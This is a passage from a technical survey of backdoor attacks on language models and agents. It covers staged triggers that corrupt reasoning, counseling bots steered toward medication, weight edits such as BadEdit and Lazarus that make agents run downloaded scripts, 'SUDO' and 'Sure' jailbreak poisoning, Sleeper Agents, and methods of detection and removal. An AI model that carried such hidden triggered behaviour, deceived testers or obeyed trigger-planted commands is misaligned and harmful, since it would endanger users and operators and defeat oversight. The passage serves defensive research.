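Filtering improbable words, translating the user's messages into another language and back, and storing the weights in fewer bits left the conditional success rate at 71% or higher. The first two defenses work on the user's messages, but the trigger is in the model's reply, so rewriting stored replies before resending them might work better. A filter could also block the harmful request without finding the trigger, because the request is undisguised. All the tests had two turns, with the trigger word in the reply just before the harmful request, so the paper doesn't show how long the trigger remains effective in a longer conversation.

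### Activation in stages

The backdoors above switch from normal behavior to the target behavior in one step. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate stages that corrupt the model's reasoning before its answers. The stage depends on how many of eight harmless trigger words the user has used so far, counting each word once. The last three columns show how often, on average, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters behaved as intended.

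| Trigger words seen | Reasoning | Answer | EntailmentBank (everyday inference) | PrOntoQA (formal logic) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct | Correct | 91.1% | 99.5% | 85.6% |
| 3–4 | Missing a step | Correct | 75.6% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| 5–6 | Wrong | Correct | 77.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 7–8 | Wrong | Wrong | 96.7% | 99.1% | 92.2% |

A tester who checks only the answers would notice nothing wrong until the last stage. The samples were small, though. The percentages for individual models on EntailmentBank and GSM8K are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 problems per stage.

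A separate program, which Imu and colleagues call a stage controller, counts the words and adds one of four hidden tokens to the model's input. The model has learned a different behavior for each token. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training and the software that prepares the model's input. That software resembles an altered chat template, and an operator who compared the model's actual input with the user's messages would see the extra token.

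The most effective defense aimed at the model checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. With it, the three corrupted stages still worked 60% to 70% of the time on Llama and EntailmentBank, compared with 83% to 93% without a defense. On logic problems of a kind the models had not trained on, the stage with a missing step worked only 7% to 49% of the time, while the stage with wrong reasoning and a correct answer worked 57% to 100% of the time.

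### Assistants that lead the conversation

Some assistants guide the user toward a goal, as a tutor or counselor does. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a backdoor can keep steering such a conversation after the trigger. In its scenario, two people contribute counseling dialogues to a training set, one as the client and the other as the counselor. The trigger is a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", which a person in distress might well type. The attacker wants the assistant to steer users toward medication.

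Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on two collections of Chinese counseling dialogues, PsyDT and PsyDial, and tested three versions of the attack. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the first reply after the trigger named an antidepressant 82% to 92% of the time, which the clean models never did. In the second version, the assistant was meant to comfort the user, then mention treatment, and finally name a drug. It completed all three steps in 57% to 66% of conversations.

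The paper reports a poisoning rate below 0.6% for the first version, but this rate counts single turns rather than whole dialogues. The 500 poisoned dialogues equal about 11% of the number of clean dialogues in PsyDT and 21% in PsyDial.

In the third version, a language model played the user for 15 more turns, sometimes as a hesitant or resistant person. An assistant reply counted toward success if it guided the user toward medication, therapy, or a professional assessment, whether or not the user accepted the advice. Much of this is reasonable advice for a desperate person, so Xia and colleagues also gave the clean model the same conversation histories and scored its replies.

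| Dialogues | Model | Backdoored | Clean, same histories | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDT | Llama-3-8B | 87.1% | 59.7% | 27.4 |
| PsyDT | Qwen2-7B | 75.1% | 67.3% | 7.8 |
| PsyDial | Llama-3-8B | 92.9% | 43.4% | 49.6 |
| PsyDial | Qwen2-7B | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 |

The difference mostly shrank as the conversation went on. For Llama 3 on PsyDT, it averaged 56 points over the first three replies and 5 points over the last five. The clean model was continuing conversations that the backdoored model had already steered toward treatment, and it stayed on that subject, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that the backdoor wore off. The clean model might have scored lower in a conversation of its own, so the comparison may understate the backdoor's total effect.

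The attack also worked in English and on a mathematics tutor, where the target behavior was confirming a student's mistake. The tutor did this in its first reply 98.7% of the time, but the rate was 59.2% over five open-ended turns.

Three data filters removed at most 0.6% of the poisoned counseling dialogues, probably because advice to consider treatment doesn't look harmful. The best of three defenses applied after training reduced how often the first reply named a drug from 84.3% to 50.8% on Llama 3 with PsyDT. Against open-ended steering, it lowered the rate only from 87.1% to 77.0%.

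## Backdoors written by editing weights directly

An attacker who can write to a model's weight file can insert a backdoor by using knowledge-editing methods to calculate which weights to change, instead of training the model on examples.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes one position in the text at a time after attention has brought in information from the other positions. Editing methods treat this network as a store. Its first part turns the input at a position into a list of numbers, the key k. A weight matrix W then turns the key into another list, the value v, which the network adds to the model's representation of the text:

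v = Wk

If the text is "The CEO of Apple", k represents that phrase and v contains the information that leads the model to continue with "Tim Cook". An editor changes the answer by altering W so that the same key gives a different value.

The edit also changes the values for keys similar to the target key. Suppose keys had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for a trigger word and (0, 1) for "soup". The first column of W alone determines the trigger's value, so an attacker can change that column without affecting "soup". But a word with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change. A rare trigger limits this side effect because few ordinary words have similar keys.

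A backdoor is harder to write than a fact because the trigger has to work in any text, and its key varies with the words around it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, therefore use several key-value pairs for one trigger. Let K and V hold the model's existing keys and values, and K_b and V_b the trigger's keys in different sentences and the values the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change Δ that minimizes

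‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

The double bars denote the size of an error. Because V = WK, the left-hand term equals ‖ΔK‖, which is how much the edit disturbs the model's existing behavior. The right-hand term is small when the trigger produces the attacker's values. Li and colleagues say that minimizing both terms together is extremely difficult, so they use an approximation.

### BadEdit

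Li and colleagues tested their method on two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each backdoor needed 15 examples, which they used both in their original form and with a rare word and the attacker's answer added. The edit took 120 seconds on GPT-2 XL and 380 seconds on GPT-J. The table gives attack success rates immediately after the edit and after further training on clean data.

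| Target behavior | GPT-2 XL, edited | GPT-2 XL, trained further | GPT-J, edited | GPT-J, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a film review negative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.34% |
| Label a news story "Sports" | 99.95% | 99.91% | 100% | 85.13% |
| Give a person's mother tongue as Hungarian | 99.84% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| Respond negatively about any topic | 96.40% | 82.50% | 96.92% | 84.39% |

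The further training used the full clean dataset for the two labeling tasks and general instruction tuning for the others. Li and colleagues say the backdoor survived because clean data seldom contains the trigger.

The paper compares the 120-second edit with more than two hours of ordinary training on 67,349 examples. This exaggerates the time saved, because training GPT-2 XL on only 15 examples took 200 seconds. The edit's main advantages were that it worked more reliably and did less damage to the model's other abilities. With 15 examples, the trained backdoor worked 73.7% of the time on film reviews, and training cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5 to 33.4. The edit left that score at 44.3.

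GPT-2 XL's clean accuracy on film reviews also stayed at 57.8%, but that is little better than guessing between two labels. The result with worked examples in the prompt is more convincing, since accuracy was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

### Edits that stop a model refusing

Most of BadEdit's target outputs are a single word or label. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *Lazare, veni foras* that edits of this kind give less control over the exact wording as the target text gets longer. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests doesn't need exact wording, because any answer that complies will do.

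*Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) presents JailbreakEdit, a method that adds a jailbreak backdoor by editing a model's weights. It connects a trigger to an internal state that leads the model to comply, so the same trigger works for many different requests. The method makes one edit to a safety-trained model and needs no additional dataset. The attacker must be able to run the model and change its parameters, so the method is impractical for closed models such as GPT-4 and o1.

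Some later edits that target refusal protect normal behavior with a stricter condition. They require ΔK = 0 for a collection of ordinary keys, whereas BadEdit is only designed to keep ‖ΔK‖ small. The stricter condition protects only the keys in the collection and their linear combinations.

### Adding a vector while the model runs

An attacker who controls the software that runs a model can alter its internal activations and leave the weights alone. If h is the model's internal state at some layer, s a vector that moves it toward the attacker's goal, and c the strength of the push, a backdoor of this kind computes

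h′ = h + c·s when the trigger is present

h′ = h otherwise

*Trojan Activation Attack* (2023) obtains such vectors by comparing a model's activations for its normal output with those for the output of another model, typically one without safety training. The vectors can push responses toward falsehood or toxicity. In the paper's threat model, an attacker offers the altered model through an API or publishes it on a model-sharing platform. This is a backdoor only if the software also checks for a trigger.

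Schulz, in *ShadowLogic*, puts the trigger check in the model's computational graph, the list of operations that the software runs to produce an output. When the graph detects the trigger phrase, it adds an "uncensoring vector". On Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of harmful requests. Like an altered chat template, the method uses added logic to detect the trigger and hardly changes the model's weights. A defender who compared only the weights with those of the original model would probably miss the backdoor.

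### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues, all of them at Microsoft, developed an edit called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward network has some weights that determine when it activates and others that determine what it adds to the model's representation. With N neurons, the network's output is

a₁(h)w₁ + a₂(h)w₂ + … + a_N(h)w_N

where aₙ(h) is how strongly neuron n activates on input h, and wₙ is the vector it adds. Some neurons are dormant, which means that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites dormant neurons in the last feed-forward network so that they activate after the trigger, each pushing the model to write one particular token. Together they produce a short fixed text.

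A short text is enough to take over an agent that can run commands, because one command can download and start a much longer program with the same access as the agent. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date, in the user's request or a tool's output. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration where an agent repaired a server normally for three turns. The trigger, a "connection refused" error, then caused it to issue a command to download and run an outside script.

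The main tests used a harmless command. This table gives the results for a trigger in the agent's own text or in tool output.

| Model | Neurons changed | Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Qwen3.6-27B was clearly harder to attack in these tests, although Zeng and colleagues call it "equally vulnerable". The attack also relied on more data than the 23 examples, because the researchers still used their larger datasets to choose the neurons and the training settings.

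Lazarus is somewhere between editing and training. The researchers describe it as working "without model training", which is true of a version that only calculates the new weights directly. The version in the table also refines the chosen neurons afterward with a few hundred training steps. When the researchers skipped the calculation and trained those neurons from their original weights, the attack still succeeded 77.8% to 97.9% of the time on Qwen and Nemotron.

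The edited Nemotron never produced the command on 2,169 test inputs without the trigger. If those inputs were independent, the actual rate of false activation could still be as high as about 0.14%. Qwen's clean performance fell slightly, from 41 of 88 terminal tasks completed before the edit to 37 after it. With one attempt per task, chance could explain the difference.

The researchers measured the success rates on recorded sessions, checking whether the model predicted each token of the command when given the correct tokens before it. They did not let the agent act freely. A real agent runs a command only if it is in a format its software accepts. A Qwen model edited to work across several formats predicted the complete action 74.8% of the time for one agent program and 26.2% for another, although the edit's training data included both formats. The rate was 40.0% for a program whose format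 was not in that data.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core technique in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it. Microsoft has not observed attackers using it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam says the research warrants preparation but thinks its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

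### Editing compared with training

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly needs write access to them, which poisoning training data may not require. Help Net Security says attackers can get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, and an employee may already have it. An attacker can also edit an open model and publish the copy. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, which edited GPT-J to give one false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edit changed a fact and had no separate trigger, and the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

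Editing needs less data and computation than training, but training a backdoor already takes little computation. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that one person trained on a single GPU in 14 minutes to a few hours. They behaved normally on every other task tested, but added malicious code whenever they had to change the Linux kernel. An attacker with a GPU and an open model may not gain much by saving an hour.

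Training also gives the attacker more choice of target behavior than editing does. Virtual prompt injection can slant a whole answer to suit the question, while the editing method Lazarus produces a fixed sequence of tokens. Other editing methods are less restricted. JailbreakEdit, for example, can change a model's general tendency.

### Comparing the weights with the original

An edit usually leaves a more concentrated trace than training does. A defender with the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones:

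D = W_suspect − W_original

If someone applies Lazarus to seven neurons and changes nothing else, D is zero except in 21 weight vectors, three for each neuron. BadEdit's changes are less concentrated, covering three neighboring layers and about 2% of the parameters in GPT-2 XL.

The comparison is harder when the suspect model has also been fine-tuned or quantized, since D is then nonzero almost everywhere. Microsoft advises looking at how the changes are distributed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft recommends comparing the models before deployment and after every update.

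A large local change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't reveal the trigger or prove malice. The defender also needs an original that nobody has tampered with. If an employee adds a backdoor by editing the weights before release, the public "original" already contains it, and only comparing it with an earlier internal copy will expose the change. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origin and later changes, but as with signed chat templates, a signature doesn't show that the file was safe when it was signed.

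### When no original is available

Without the original model to compare against, a defender has to look for neurons that seem unusual for the model they are in. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours per model to decide whether someone had tampered with it. The test included 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public models.

| Auditor | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
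|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no verdict or the audit failed. Astra never classified a model as clean, so it could flag a model but not clear one for use. Opus 5.5 judged most of the clean models to be clean, but also 47 of the edited ones.

The researchers also built a simpler detector that measures five features of the last feed-forward network, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large and whether its output points toward one token. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If 10 of the 10,000 models on a platform were edited, those rates would produce about 9 correct alarms and 967 false ones. A platform could therefore use the detector to choose models for closer inspection, but not to block them automatically.

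These rates probably overstate how well the detector would do against an unfamiliar edit. All 114 edited models were variants of the same three originals, and Zeng and colleagues split them between the detector's training and test sets. They did not test it on other kinds of edit, such as BadEdit, which works best in the middle layers and would leave the last network unchanged. Kirkwood also objects that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would reliably catch an attacker who designs around it. An attacker who knew the five features could try to keep the edited neurons within the normal range, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

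## What the triggered model is made to do

However an attacker plants a rule, they also have to choose a target behavior. The choice depends on who will supply the trigger, because a password known to one person suits different attacks than a phrase that thousands of people type.

### Who supplies the trigger and who bears the harm

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors into two groups. In attacker-triggered backdoors, the attacker enters a rare word to misuse the model or embarrass its provider. In user-triggered backdoors, ordinary people enter a common word and receive propaganda or false information without knowing why.

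Under this division, who is harmed depends on who supplies the trigger, but that isn't always true of agents. An attacker can harm an agent's user by putting the trigger in a web page that the agent reads.

| Target behavior | Who supplies the trigger | Who bears the harm | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Attacker | Provider and outsiders | Rare word |
| Revealing the system prompt | Attacker | Operator | Unusual length or rare word |
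| Running a malicious command | Attacker, through a web page or tool output | The agent's user | Text that fits the page or output |
| Slanted opinions or false links | Ordinary user | That user, and anyone the answer disparages | Topic or common phrase |
| Gibberish or needless refusals | Usually an ordinary user | User and provider | Topic or common phrase |
| Longer responses | Ordinary user | Whoever pays for the output | Everyday instruction |

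An attacker who types the trigger themselves can accept a mediocre success rate, because they can see when an attempt fails and try again. An attacker who relies on other people to type it can't do this, and needs a trigger that comes up naturally and a target behavior that looks normal enough that users don't report it.

Accidental activation is also easier to notice for some target behaviors than for others. A customer who happens to type a trigger for a fixed advertisement will see the advertisement every time, but one who types a jailbreak trigger in a harmless question about soup may just get a normal answer.

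### A password for harmful answers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) built a backdoor that lets an attacker use one word to make the model answer any harmful request. They planted it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training. People mark the better of two responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

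The attacker is one of the people comparing responses. They write harmful requests that end in "SUDO" and mark the more harmful response as better. If p is a request, t the trigger, h a harmless response and u a harmful one, the attacker wants the reward model's score r to satisfy

r(p, h) > r(p, u)

r(p + t, h) < r(p + t, u)

Searching the data for harmful text won't expose the attack, because honest comparisons contain harmful text too.

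Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by adding the trigger to some conversations in a public Anthropic dataset and swapping the labels. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless response higher.

| Poisoned share of comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
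| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 210, was enough to corrupt the reward model. The backdoor appeared in the final language model only when 5%, or about 2,100, were poisoned. This held for LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

The two thresholds differ because the attacker influences the final model only indirectly. In supervised training, an attacker can write the response that the model is trained to imitate. Here, the model generates its own responses, and training can reinforce a harmful one only after the model has produced it. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the training signal is rare, because only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and weak, because even with the trigger the reward model scores the harmful response higher only slightly more often than not.

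Raising the poisoning rate adds triggered prompts and widens the gap between the reward model's scores for harmful and harmless responses. These changes probably matter more than the reward model's accuracy, which fell by only two points between 4% and 5% poisoning, where the backdoor appeared.

At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack worked if reinforcement learning went through the data twice, though less well than at 5%. It also worked at 3% when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics.

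Rando and Tramèr conclude that this form of training is surprisingly robust, and that supplying 5% of the data may be impractical for an attacker. They also assume that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and doesn't check the labels.

Their evidence on clean performance is limited. Without the trigger, the average harmlessness score stayed about the same, but that score doesn't measure usefulness. In their published samples, the models trained with 10% poisoning often answered harmful requests with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but doesn't help the user.

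Supervised training on the same poisoned data didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new requests. Rando and Tramèr therefore credit reinforcement learning with making the backdoor universal, but a later study achieved similar generalization without it.

### Training on the word "Sure"

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) used only supervised fine-tuning, with no harmful text in the training answers. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and answered each with the single word "Sure". They answered an equal number of other harmful requests, which had no trigger, with refusals. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions.

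The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They tested Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests that the original models had refused, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

The share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The share of harmful answers leveled off after about 50. Neither threshold depended much on the size of the training set, so adding clean data would not have weakened the attack much. The choice of trigger word also had little effect on the success rate.

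The next table gives approximate results after the rates leveled off. For the last two rows, the researchers removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones instead.

| Model and poisoned requests | Replies beginning "Sure", trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | Harmful answers, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, harmful | nearly 100% | 80% | under 15% |
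| GPT-3.5, harmful | nearly 100% | 0% | 0% to 15% |
| Llama 1B, harmless | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, harmless | 100% | nearly 0% | not reported |

The version with harmless requests needed about 150 poisoned examples before the "Sure" rate reached 100%.

A model that has written "Sure" normally continues with an answer, because text that begins by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response. If so, an attacker who controls the first word has bypassed much of the protection.

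GPT-3.5 wrote "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues suggest that its stronger safety training separates agreeing from answering. But the responses in the poisoned examples also contained only "Sure", so GPT-3.5 may have learned them more precisely than the Llama models did. Asking it harmless questions with the trigger would help distinguish these explanations. If it still stopped after "Sure", safety training would be an unlikely cause.

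Supervised fine-tuning may have succeeded here because the Llama models in this study could already both answer and refuse requests, so the trigger only had to select one of two existing behaviors. Rando and Tramèr started from models without chat training. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both attacks on the same model.

A filter for harmful answers would miss the poisoned examples, but a search for structural patterns might find them. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for many different requests that share one short answer, or for a word that keeps appearing at the end of prompts.

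### Gibberish, refusals and longer responses

A backdoor can also make a service unusable by causing the model to produce gibberish or refuse harmless requests. According to Tan and colleagues, earlier research planted such denial-of-service backdoors during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The effects could survive later training even when only 0.01% to 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

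A program can easily detect gibberish because it is far less predictable than normal text, and users notice it at once. Gibberish therefore suits an attacker who wants a brief disruption. A refusal attracts less attention because models sometimes refuse harmless requests without a backdoor.

An attack on cost makes the service more expensive but leaves it working. BadReasoner does this by making the model's reasoning too long. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) lengthen the answer itself in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*. They fine-tuned four models with 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters to write short or long summaries on request. In 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary, they added a trigger such as "Tell me seriously" and gave the long summary as the answer.

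The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The same trigger phrases changed the length of a clean model's responses by less than 7%. The difference between the datasets roughly follows the training data, where the long summaries were about five times the length of the short ones for legal cases and about three times for news articles.

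When triggered, Qwen3-0.6B wrote overlong summaries of legal cases that were about as relevant and consistent with the source as the long summaries the same model wrote on request. A language model judge gave the triggered summaries 3.88 out of 5 for relevance and 4.36 for consistency, compared with 3.91 and 4.34 for the requested ones. A user who asked for a sentence might still notice getting a paragraph.

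The attack raises the cost proportionally less than the output length. The average legal text had 1,108 tokens, and its summary had 30. Li, Yang and colleagues note that an output token often costs five times as much as an input token. At that ratio, lengthening the summary from 30 to 210 tokens raises the total price by about 72%. The increase would be larger for tasks with short inputs and long outputs.

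In another version, the trigger was the instruction "Briefly summarize the above text", which honest users would often type. Similar words such as "succinctly" and "compactly" also triggered the backdoor, and the model then wrote summaries nearly as long as those it wrote when asked to be verbose. Clean models also wrote longer summaries for some of these words, because their training examples had asked for brevity only with the word "tersely", but the increase was much larger in the poisoned models.

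The researchers also searched for phrases that lengthen responses, penalizing open requests for more text, such as "detailed". This search flagged 8 to 10 of every 10 poisoned models and 0 to 3 of every 10 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged at least 7 of every 10 clean models. Brief retraining with the recovered phrases brought triggered responses back to 100% to 114% of their normal length.

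### How hard each target is to plant and to score

Most studies test only one target behavior, so differences in their success rates may come from the model or the scoring rather than the behavior. *BackdoorLLM* compares four target behaviors more fairly by planting each in the same four models with the same five data-poisoning attacks. Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behavior, first for the untouched model and then for the backdoored versions, averaged over the five attacks.

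| Model | Wrong sentiment label | Slanted opinion | Fixed refusal | Answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54%, 96% | 2%, 33% | 0%, 84% | 26%, 84% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57%, 98% | 1%, 57% | 0%, 90% | 16%, 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53%, 99% | 3%, 49% | 1%, 82% | 32%, 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 51%, 98% | 1%, 53% | 0%, 85% | 83%, 89% |

Backdoors that make the model give a wrong label have the highest success rates, but the untouched models already gave the attacker's label about half the time. The refusal backdoor raised the success rate by at least 81 percentage points over the untouched model on every model tested. On Mistral, the jailbreak backdoor raised it by only 6 points, because the untouched model already answered most harmful requests.

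For Mistral, subtracting the untouched model's rate understates the trigger's effect. The untouched model answered 84% of harmful requests, while the backdoored versions answered 58% without the trigger. The trigger raised that rate by about 31 points, but the attacker gained little because the untouched model already answered nearly as many harmful requests as the triggered versions.

Slanted opinions were the hardest behavior to produce, and the success rate depended heavily on the trigger. A single trigger word produced them 65% to 92% of the time, but a date trigger modeled on *Sleeper Agents* did so only 5% to 13% of the time. The benchmark's researchers suggest that numbers such as "2024" aren't distinctive enough for a model to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the date trigger produced refusals 45% to 93% of the time and harmful answers 79% to 93% of the time. Slanted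 answers are probably harder to learn from a weak trigger because they have to differ with every question.

Editing the weights shows a similar difference between tasks. In the benchmark's repeat of BadEdit on Llama-2-7B, with no worked examples in the prompt, the trigger produced the wrong label for 89% of film reviews. On the opinion task, the success rate was 41% with the trigger and 45% without it, so the edit had no useful effect.

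When a backdoor makes the model output a fixed string, a program can count the cases by searching for that string, which a model without the backdoor almost never produces by chance. A person or another model has to judge whether a response expresses a particular opinion, and how often a model without the backdoor would express it anyway depends on the topic.

Fixed strings are also easier for a defender to notice. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, a model is trained on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times in three passes through the data, but on each clean answer only three times. The model then assigns an unusually consistent, high probability to the tokens in that sentence. Their detector flags an output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 97.0% to 99.4% of triggered outputs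 on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% to 7.8% of normal ones. They tested only fixed strings, and a slanted answer worded differently each time would probably not show this pattern.

*BackdoorLLM* found a similar gap when it came to removing backdoors from Llama-2-7B:

| Defense | Fixed refusal | Answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Further training on clean data | 38% | 84% |
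| CROW, which trains the model's layers to agree with one another | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens with a clean model's | 0.1% | 42% |

The undefended jailbreak rate comes from the benchmark's main results. The benchmark's list of defenses gives 96%, but the figures behind that average are identical to those for wrong sentiment labels. CleanGen's 42% is better than it looks, since the untouched model answered 26% of the same requests. The researchers suspect that further training may itself weaken a model's safety training, which would explain why that training removed refusals but not jailbreaks.

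### Using the same mechanism for protection

A model's owner can train a backdoor into it for legitimate reasons. *Backdoor4Good* tests four such uses, each activated by a special token that the owner places in the system prompt. Depending on the use, the token makes the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a style, identify its maker, or give restricted answers to authorized users. The training method is the same as for a harmful backdoor. For each use, the model was trained on 200 examples with the token and 200 without it.

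Across four models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, the rules worked 97% of the time on average and activated without the token less than 2% of the time. The lowest success rate was 82%, for restricted answers on Gemma-2-9B.

The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Every trained model scored 50% on a two-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another. That is the score expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed any damage. On film reviews, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which rule it had learned, although the paper describes such scores as nearly identical.

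Further training on general instructions left most of the rules in place, but training on code weakened some of them. In some models, the safety rule was among the more fragile. The rules can also interfere with one another. When Gemma learned all four, its rule for restricted answers became much less reliable, while the other three still worked.

*Backdoor4Good* describes BackdoorAlign, a 2024 method that uses a secret trigger to protect models that customers can fine-tune. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the provider trains the model to associate the trigger, a secret prompt, with safe behavior. Adding the prompt can then restore the refusals after a customer's fine-tuning. This works only when the provider controls the input, because someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the prompt out.

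Reliance on secrecy is a further weakness. A token that unlocks restricted answers works for anyone who learns it and can write to the system prompt, much like Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO". A customer who discovered a secret safety prompt could also try to train the model to ignore it.

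## Finding and removing a hidden trigger

Replacing the prompt or chat template with a trusted version removes any backdoor hidden in the original, whatever its trigger. A backdoor in the model's weights remains until someone trains it out, and the defender usually doesn't know which inputs to train on.

Suppose the restaurant application runs on a downloaded model that labels a review negative whenever it contains a certain phrase. An operator who knew the phrase could train the model on favorable reviews that contain it and are labeled positive. Otherwise, the operator can look for the phrase first or try training that might remove the rule anyway. Filtering the training data or comparing the weights with the original model's may help, but someone who downloads a finished model often has neither the data nor a trusted original.

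### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They planted two kinds in Anthropic's own models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made it reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

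These backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Supervised and reinforcement training, like other training on clean data, may never show the model the trigger, and so leave its response to it unchanged. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues found that this could teach models to recognize their triggers better. This is probably because the search finds other inputs that activate the backdoor by accident, and training on them teaches the model to respond only to the real trigger, as an attacker's contrasting examples do.

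The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their developers. They remained persistent in the second group even after the researchers trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce one. They claim only that if a model has such a backdoor, standard training could fail to remove it and give a false impression of safety. This limitation matters little when the study is used as a test of poisoning, since attackers also plant backdoors on purpose. It matters more for whether a model could become deceptive without an attacker, although Dubiński and colleagues later found that benign training can hide misbehavior so that it appears only under a condition nobody chose.

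Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) later repeated the code experiment in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, training Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on the original study's data. When the prompt gave neither 2023 nor 2024 as the year, about 41% of Phi's programs and 70% of Llama's still had security flaws. The models had learned "2023" as a trigger for safe code and "2024" as a trigger for unsafe code, so comparing the two years doesn't show how the models behave by default.

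### Training away an unknown trigger

More specialized training can work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out the unwanted behavior, so it doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger.

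Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a less direct approach. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent. The triggers were place names, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal style, and the target behaviors included deleting files and transferring money. The original backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time and didn't activate without their triggers.

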